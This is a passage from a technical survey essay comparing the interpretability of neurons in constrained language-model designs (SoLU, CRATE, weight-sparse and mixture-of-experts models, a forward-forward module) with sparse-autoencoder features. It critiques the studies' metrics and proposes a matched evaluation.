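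Cammarata warns against taking the percentage too seriously, and says it is in the essay only because early readers felt lost without a rough number. The percentage depends partly on how many weak activations the auditor includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These are related to the ship, so including them makes the neuron's role broader but not arbitrary. The auditor could set the threshold for inclusion at a percentile or at a fraction of the neuron's highest activation, and the two can give different results. For the uneven version of C, a threshold at half the maximum includes only cats, while one at the 90th percentile also includes the cars.

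The percentage also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two. When Cammarata considered only strong activations and asked whether the mixtures were arbitrary, the share that were not arbitrary rose to about 97%, though the samples were small.

The *Titanic* neuron also shows how a tool that uses only inputs can make a neuron look polysemantic when it isn't. Some of the neuron's firings seemed unrelated to the ship, but in many of them the next word was "boat". The tool used only the text before each firing, so its analysis left out what the neuron was helping to predict.

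Cammarata explains most of the remaining variety as neurons expanding from one job into neighbouring ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing obvious in common. A rater who saw only those two would call the neuron polysemantic, but might not after seeing the whole sequence. Having one main job is therefore a looser standard than standing for one concept, and a neuron could meet it while failing most of the tests based on inputs.

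### Other models and other texts

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons had to stay active on each token in 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
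|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The researchers also correct the figure for the Goodfire model. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token, and excluded it from their percentage. With that expert included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. The researchers also suspect that experts' neurons look more selective in some models because the router sorts tokens.

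These counts don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, because 286,000 neurons could each have a clear meaning. But they limit how useful clear neurons are, since Zhang and Wang's point that nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms applies much more strongly to one with 286,000. The circuits of Arora and colleagues need only 200 neurons because they only have to preserve a preference between two verb forms, whereas the aim in the 23-model study is to preserve the model's predictions in general. A researcher may need only a small circuit to understand one behaviour, but would need vastly more neurons to list everything the model is doing on a single token.

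testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different doubt, about which texts Goodfire used. Much of the interest in interpretability comes from the hope of predicting how models will behave in unfamiliar situations, so explanations that work on ordinary text may not be enough. The essay suggests trying prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, strings of random words, odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

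The essay has no evidence that neurons behave differently on such texts, but this is worth checking because the apparent meaning of units in the BERT study changed from one dataset to another. Tigges and colleagues did go beyond existing text by writing passages from the descriptions, and these made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but it is a poor way to discover a second function because the passages are based on the function already described.

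### Disentanglement tests for extracted features

Extracted features also need causal tests. SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, includes three tests of whether researchers can change one concept without disturbing others.

RAVEL uses facts about things such as cities. For example, it might try to make a language model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The test encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, learns which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the altered vector back into the model. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. If one feature carried both country and language, copying it would change both, for a score of $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. Copying nothing would also score 0.5, so only results well above that show that the SAE separates the two facts. Even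 a good score doesn't guarantee that training found the right features, because some of the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues also did well on a test of this kind.

Another test removes a misleading association from a classifier. The training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. Researchers then ablate the SAE features most relevant to gender and test the classifier on data with every combination of gender and profession. If ablation raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 0.9, the score is $(0.8 - 0.6)/(0.9 - 0.6) \approx 0.67$.

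Targeted probe perturbation extends this to several concepts, each with its own classifier. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the accuracy that the classifier for concept $j$ loses when researchers ablate the features chosen for concept $i$. The score is the average loss for the intended concept minus the average loss for the others:

$$S = \underset{i = j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\Delta_{ij} - \underset{i \neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\Delta_{ij}$$

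(The benchmark's page writes the differences with the opposite sign, which would give the best SAEs negative scores.) Suppose the concepts are "dog", "cat" and "car". If ablating D lowers the dog classifier's accuracy by 0.3 and doesn't affect the others, D contributes 0.3 to the score. If ablating C lowers the accuracy of the cat and car classifiers by 0.15 each, C contributes only $0.15 - 0.075 = 0.075$ as a cat feature, because the average drop for the dog and car classifiers is subtracted.

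Matryoshka SAEs did best on all three tests at the sparsity levels researchers typically use. SAEs trained on a real language model generally scored well above SAEs trained on a random one on the benchmark, but not on targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the classifiers for the random model start with much lower accuracy, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

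Only RAVEL measures the effect on what the language model writes. The other two measure the effect on classifiers that the researchers trained, which may use information that the model ignores. All three can change several features at once, so a dictionary that spreads "gender" over 20 features could score as well as one with a single gender feature.

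## Constrained neurons compared with extracted features

Constraining a network can make it perform worse, and an SAE leaves out part of the network it describes. Researchers choosing between the two would like to know which gives more units that stand for one concept, but few studies have measured both in the same way. Most studies compare a constrained network only with an ordinary one, and nearly every design has its own test.

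### Whether sparse activations are enough

Bricken and colleagues doubt that a sparse design can ever make every neuron in a language model monosemantic. In their example with four contexts, training favours a neuron that covers two of them over a neuron that covers one, and this follows from a general rule. Suppose every context has its own next word and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If $H$ is entropy, the average loss is

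$$H(\text{context}) - H(\text{neuron})$$

The second term measures how much the neuron's state narrows down the context. It is highest, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when the neuron is on half the time, and only about 0.06 when the neuron is on 1% of the time. Training can therefore lower the loss by making a rarely active neuron respond to more contexts, related or not.

The argument depends on the loss function. Suppose the loss is instead the squared error between the model's four predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A neuron for one context gives an error of 0 there and $2/3$ in each of the other three, while a neuron for two contexts gives an error of $1/2$ in all four. Both average $1/2$, so this loss does not favour the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAEs are trained on squared error but language models are not, so a sparse SAE can avoid the pressure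 towards polysemantic neurons that a sparse language model faces.

The example also assumes that no two contexts share a next word. Suppose instead that two of the contexts are breeds of dog and two are kinds of car. Half the time the next word is specific to the context, and otherwise it is "dog" for the breeds and "car" for the kinds of car.

| The neuron is on for | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Both breeds of dog | 1.04 |
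| One breed of dog | 1.34 |
| One breed of dog and one kind of car | 1.39 |

Training now favours a general dog neuron like D over a neuron for one breed like A, and both over a mixture like C. A network with too few neurons has to combine contexts, but it may do best by combining related ones.

Cammarata reports this pattern in an image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, which other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. This made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks stood for coarser concepts rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a smaller network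 had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars.

None of these changes was meant to make neurons selective, so an ordinary design improvement may make them as selective as a deliberate constraint does. But the figure comes from an informal essay, and "easily interpretable" is a looser standard than standing for exactly one concept. Automated comparisons between sizes would also be difficult, because similarity scores are higher for narrow concepts. The small networks, whose neurons stand for broader concepts, would score as less monosemantic even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

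### Softmax linear units

An early constraint made the neurons in a layer compete. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function of a language model with SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If one neuron in a group of four has an input of 4 and the others have 0, that neuron keeps nearly all of its value. If all four have an input of 1, each falls to 0.25. Activations therefore shrink much more when a concept is spread over many neurons than when it has its own neuron.

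On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size, restored the performance. But the rescaling also enlarges whatever SoLU has shrunk. The sum in the denominator is the same for every neuron, so normalisation cancels it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \odot e^{x})$$

Elhage and colleagues suspect that this lets the network keep superposition in its weaker activations. Barez and colleagues conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress concepts, and they see this as a reason to constrain the whole network.

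Some of the researchers tested each neuron by spending a minute or two looking at around 20 passages on which it fired strongly. They called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 SoLU neurons and 60 ordinary ones without knowing which were which. SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers. With 64 layers, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of 60.

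Part of the improvement may not come from competition between neurons, because a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models. The size of the improvement also varied by rater. All three raters passed about 60% of SoLU neurons, but two passed about 40% of ordinary neurons, while the third, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, passed only about 20%.

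Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the test, because it shows only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. This weakness is especially serious for SoLU, which cleans up strong activations and may push everything else into weak ones. The uneven version of C, for example, would pass as a cat neuron. A design could therefore improve its score by turning evenly mixed neurons into unevenly mixed ones.

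### Sparse coding and sparse weights

Other designs constrain more of the network. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, put the calculation that finds a sparse code inside every layer of a model called CRATE. If $Z$ is the vector entering this part of the layer and $D$ is a learned set of directions, the layer starts with all activations $A$ at zero and updates them twice:

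$$A \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A - \eta D^{\top}(DA - Z) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

The middle term moves the activations toward values that reconstruct $Z$, in steps of size $\eta$. The last term subtracts a constant, which sets weak activations to zero. The layer then passes on the reconstruction, $DA$. These neurons are much like SAE features, except that the rest of the network uses them directly. Later layers never receive what the reconstruction leaves out, so the neurons describe everything the layer passes on, whereas an SAE leaves part of it undescribed.

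CRATE's neurons received automated description scores up to 103% higher than those of neurons in a similar GPT-2 model. A relative gain is hard to interpret without the starting score. For example, a correlation that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 has doubled but still indicates a poor description.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and restricted the connections between neurons by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others. They also forced about three quarters of the activations at each point to be zero, so the results don't fully separate the effect of sparse weights from that of sparse activations.

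They evaluated the models with 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the error on that task low. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall loss. Deleting these few units from the full network severely damaged its performance on the task.

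The circuit for quotation marks needs only 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark.

In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability.

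This is strong evidence that Gao and colleagues understood the circuits, but a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons. Across the full training distribution, only some units of the quotation circuit were exactly monosemantic. Gao and colleagues reported no overall percentage and did not compare the neurons with SAE features.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies single weights instead of neurons. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

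For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small translators between the two at every layer. Each translator works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. This gives an explanation of the existing model, but as with an SAE, the explanation can be inaccurate.

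### Experts and the sorting of tokens

Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, are sparse to save computation, using only a few experts per token. Some researchers think this sparsity also makes the experts specialise. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) put 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so they built each expert by joining one of 512 first halves to one of 512 second halves.

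Park and colleagues present examples of experts that each seem to have one meaning. Two of them respond to the letters "Bay", one in place names and the other in "Bayesian". But seven of the ten strongest tokens listed for the place-name expert are "Water", from names such as San Diego County Water Authority. The paper's label, "Bay Areas", does not describe this expert well, though the expert may still have a single theme, such as regional bodies.

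In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) used 58 labelled concepts, including parts of speech and kinds of code, to test experts in existing commercial-style models. For each concept, they trained a classifier on the activation of one neuron, then on the best two, four and so on up to 64. One neuron often did almost as well as many in mixture-of-experts models, but was often not enough in ordinary models. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models was larger in those that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. One with about one billion active parameters beat an ordinary model from the same family with seven billion.

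However, Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, and reported the best expert in the best layer. This can raise a neuron's score without making the neuron more selective. Suppose half the tokens in a set are nouns, but 90% of those that reach one expert are nouns. A neuron that fires on every token it receives has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score as a noun detector is 0.95. On the original set, a neuron that always fires would score 0.67. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they don't describe rebalancing the tokens after routing. Routers that choose from more experts may sort tokens more finely, which could also explain part of the trend.

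inneratom-ai measured the effect of this sorting directly. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only when the researchers looked at the tokens the router had sent. They then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from having similar tokens grouped together. The researchers have not repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied at Goodfire, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

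Suppose neuron C belongs to an expert that receives only pictures of animals. It fires on 50 cats and never on a car, because the router never sends it cars. Calling it a cat neuron accurately describes what it does in that network. But the selectivity comes from the router, so comparing C with neurons in an ordinary network is unfair unless their inputs are filtered the same way.

### The forward-forward study

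Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, sort inputs by label rather than with a learned router. They train a three-layer module on embeddings from the image model CLIP. The training rule constrains the module's neurons, but the module is still a second model attached to a finished one, as an SAE is. Unlike an SAE, it is not trained to reconstruct the embeddings, so there is no reconstruction error to measure how much of CLIP it leaves out.

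The method builds on the forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. Networks usually learn by sending an error signal backward through all their layers, but in this algorithm each layer learns separately to respond strongly to "positive" inputs and weakly to "negative" ones. Tang and colleagues create each input by adding the embeddings of two images. The images come from the same coarse class for a positive input, such as two dogs, and from different classes for a negative input, such as a dog and a car.

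Every layer also divides its neurons equally among the classes, and an image passes only through the group for its own class. If a group has $k$ neurons with activations $h_1, \dots, h_k$, its "goodness" is their mean square:

$$G = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} h_m^2$$

Each layer is trained to minimise

$$-\ln \sigma(G_{\text{pos}} - \theta_{\text{pos}}) - \ln \sigma(\theta_{\text{neg}} - G_{\text{neg}})$$

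where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function used in earlier scores and the two $\theta$ values are thresholds. The loss is low if goodness is well above its threshold for positive inputs and well below it for negative ones.

Tang and colleagues argue that each group is trained only on its own class, so it cannot learn the boundaries between classes and must discover distinctions within one. The negative inputs contradict this. A dog group has to respond strongly to two dogs and weakly to a dog plus a car, so it learns to tell dogs from cars. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, $(1,0)$ for any dog and $(0,1)$ for any car. A neuron with weights $(1,-1)$ has an activation of 2 on two dogs and 0 on a dog plus a car. This neuron satisfies the objective, yet it is a general dog neuron like D. If there were ten equally common breeds, a neuron for one breed would respond to only 19% of the positive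 pairs. The objective therefore does not obviously favor breed neurons.

Another claimed advantage is that the neurons can capture concepts that no single direction in the embedding expresses. This can be true only of neurons in the second and third layers, because a first-layer neuron, like an SAE feature, applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the embedding.

The evaluation had four steps:

1. Rank all the images by how strongly each neuron responds, and keep the top 20.
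2. Measure the average CLIP similarity of those 20 images, and select the 20 neurons in each layer with the highest values.
3. Have GPT-5.4-mini caption each image and write one sentence about what the images have in common.
4. Have GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash read the captions and decide, for each image, whether the sentence applies.

Over 430 neurons and 8,600 images, the sentence applied 82.9% of the time according to the first judge and 82.4% according to the second. The judges gave the same answer for 91.0% of the images. Two judges who each say yes about 83% of the time would agree on about 71% of the images by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

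$$\kappa = \frac{0.910 - 0.713}{1 - 0.713} \approx 0.69$$

The agreement in the paper is 0.687, which is fairly good. But it concerns only whether a sentence fits a caption, and does not test whether the neuron stands for one concept.

The total of 430 neurons is also unexplained. Twenty neurons from each of three layers, for two datasets, would make 120, and 430 isn't a multiple of 20. The appendix contains only example images and doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

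A larger problem is that the neurons were not a random sample. The ImageNet module had about 300 coarse classes and needed at least one neuron per class, so 20 selected neurons were at most about 7% of a layer. The result describes the best neurons, and the study does not give the average for the rest.

The scoring is also lenient. The study uses the same 20 images to write the sentence and to test it, and includes no images that leave the neuron inactive. If C's top images were ten cats and ten cars, "cats" would score 0.5, the study's threshold for a meaningful neuron, and "cats and cars" would score 1. A vague sentence that applied to almost any photograph would also score 1.

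The module takes CLIP embeddings as input, and the study also uses CLIP similarity to choose which neurons to test, which makes the lack of a random baseline more serious. In the BERT study, random directions produced top sentences that shared a pattern as often as neurons did, so a module with random weights might also contain 20 neurons per layer with coherent top images. The CLIP study does not score such a module or an SAE trained on the same embeddings.

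The supplied labels could help in the same way as a router. The other dataset, STL-10, has ten classes, including dogs, cats and cars. If the evaluation sent each image only to the group for its class, the top images for every neuron in the dog group would all be dogs, whatever the neuron's weights. The paper reports computing each neuron's response to every image but doesn't say whether the routing was switched off.

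The evidence for a hierarchy consists of chosen examples. A first-layer neuron responds to eggnog, a second-layer neuron to things that fasten or link, such as chains, knots and padlocks, and a third-layer neuron to water in the background. The concepts seem to become more abstract, but water in the background is not a broader category that includes padlocks or eggnog. Nothing links neurons in one layer to narrower ones in another, so the tests for parent and child concepts don't yet apply. The labels may also partly explain the second-layer example, if chains, knots and padlocks all belong to one of the 300 coarse classes.

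Tang and colleagues also trained whole networks with their method. These networks did better than earlier forward-forward networks but usually much worse than networks trained the ordinary way. On STL-10, for example, their accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 91.7% for ordinary training.

### Studies that scored both kinds of unit

Two studies allow a more direct comparison. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model called MoE-X. Its experts use ReLU, so many of their neurons output exactly zero, and its router sends each token to the experts it estimates will have the fewest active neurons.

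Several designs were trained on records of chess games, where the position on the board provides many known concepts. Coverage is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each property of the board, averaged over all the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the position can be recovered from the neurons together. All the models in the table predict moves about equally well.

| Design | Coverage | Reconstruction |
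|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GPT-2 style) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, a standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet did worse than the ordinary network, although their designers had reported more interpretable units. Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims in this field need re-examination. Their results don't completely refute the designers' reports, because the measures differ. The SoLU ratings covered only strong activations. The claims about Monet concern whole experts, while Yang and colleagues scored neurons.

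The paper's conclusion that sparsity helps is not fully consistent with its table, since switching the ordinary network to ReLU made it sparser but lowered its coverage. MoE-X had little advantage over Switch in coverage. Both had more neurons to choose from than the ordinary network, and extra neurons can raise a best score but never lower it. They had 16,384 neurons in the layer (eight experts with 2,048 each), compared with 4,096 in the ordinary network.

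The same issue affects the comparison with SAEs. An SAE with 4,096 features had a coverage of 0.45. A network with a wide layer and a similar total number of parameters reached 0.53 without an SAE, but it had 8,192 neurons. The ordinary network in the table, which had as many units as the SAE, scored only 0.356. This suggests that the wide network's lead may be due to its number of units, though the comparison is rough because the 0.356 comes from a separate experiment.

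Coverage also scores concepts, not individual neurons. In a layer with the four invented neurons, D covers "dog" perfectly, while C has an F1 score of 0.5 for both "cat" and "car", so the average across the three concepts is 0.67. Adding a thousand neurons with no meaning would not change this average, even though they would make up nearly the whole layer.

Yang and colleagues made a second comparison on ordinary text, using detection scores for 1,000 randomly chosen units per model. The smaller MoE-X scored about the same as an SAE on GPT-2 Small, and the medium one scored higher. But the medium MoE-X uses experts based on a model nearly three times the size of GPT-2 Small, and the comparison did not include an SAE on a medium-sized model.

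Park and colleagues compared Monet with SAE features by removing knowledge. For each of 14 subjects, such as biology or law, they switched off the units most associated with it and tested the model on all 14. The table averages the published results for every pair of subjects.

| Model and units removed | Accuracy lost on the target subject, in points | Accuracy lost on other subjects, in points |
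|---|---|---|
| Monet experts | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| SAE features in Gemma 2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Experts in OLMoE, a standard mixture of experts | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Neurons in an ordinary model | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Monet's experts look far more specific than the SAE features, but the SAE results barely depend on which features the researchers removed. Accuracy on business questions fell by 7.7 to 9.6 points whichever subject they targeted. Most of the drop therefore came from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. To isolate the effect of removing features, the researchers would have had to compare against the accuracy with the SAE in place and nothing removed. Measured from that baseline, removing the features probably had very little effect, either because the features don't separate the subjects or because the method chose the wrong ones.

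The test also distinguishes only between whole school subjects. An expert that responded to both proteins and beetles would count as a biology expert, and removing it would harm only biology.

The direct comparisons can be put side by side.

| Study and measure | Constrained neurons or experts | SAE features | Main difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, chess coverage | 0.53 (wide network); 0.428 (MoE-X) | 0.45 | 8,192 and 16,384 neurons against 4,096 features |
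| Yang and colleagues, detection | Small MoE-X about equal, medium MoE-X better | Baseline | SAE only on the small GPT-2 |
| Park and colleagues, loss on target minus loss on other subjects | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | SAE figure includes reconstruction error; different base models |

These results don't settle which kind of unit is more often monosemantic, but they do show that inserting an SAE can make a model perform much worse. On one collection of web text, an SAE raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, from 22.8 to 31.6. The small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, though it also uses more parameters per token. In Park and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 2B averaged 57.1% on eight benchmarks. The average fell to 47.3% when SAEs replaced the outputs of its MLPs, the parts of each layer that contain the neurons. The largest Monet model averaged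 51.1%, against 52.0% for an ordinary model of similar size, so its constraint reduced performance much less.

### A matched comparison

In a fair test, researchers would train two networks, one ordinary and one constrained, on the same data with the same amount of computation. They would then train an SAE on the same layer of each and score each network's neurons and extracted features separately. Scoring the constrained network's features would show whether extraction still finds anything that the constrained neurons miss.

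The SAEs should have as many features as the layer has neurons. Since SAEs usually have many more, which is a legitimate advantage, the researchers should also repeat the test with larger SAEs and wider networks and report how the scores change with the number of units. They should compare units that fire about equally often. Otherwise, a dictionary of narrow units like A could score higher than one of broad units like D merely because its units are narrower. They should separately report units that never fire, since leaving them out would hide wasted capacity.

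Researchers should score a random sample of units, drawn before anyone has measured how coherent they are. Judges should not know where a unit comes from, and they should see new inputs from its whole range of activation, along with closely related inputs on which it stays inactive. The sample also has to be large. Researchers would need about 1,500 units of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65% monosemantic. The SoLU study used 60 of each at each model size, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

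Any sorting of inputs should be the same for constrained neurons and extracted features. For a mixture-of-experts model, one solution is to score every neuron on all tokens and count its activation as zero on tokens the router sends to other experts. A second test could sort the tokens with k-means and score an ordinary network's neurons within each group, to measure the effect of sorting alone. For a method that uses labels, such as that of Tang and colleagues, the natural comparison is a separate SAE for each coarse class, trained on the same embeddings. This would take fairly little compute, because CLIP would not need retraining.

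The same table should include, as random controls, a constrained network with random weights, an SAE with a random encoder and, for the forward-forward module, random weights followed by the same selection of neurons. Each design should be judged by how far it exceeds its own control, rather than one shared control, because a router or a set of labels can make even random neurons look selective.

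Researchers can measure how much each method harms the network by the rise in its loss. For an SAE, this is the increase when its reconstruction replaces the original activations. For a constrained network, it is how much higher the loss is than that of an ordinary network with the same training. For instance, when GPT-2's perplexity rises from 22.8 to 31.6, its loss rises by $\ln(31.6/22.8) \approx 0.33$. Researchers could then compare the share of monosemantic units at equal loss.

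However, a rise in loss from an SAE means that the explanation is less faithful, while the original model's answers stay the same. The same rise in a constrained network means that the model itself gives worse answers. A researcher who wants a complete account of a small network might accept this when a company would not.
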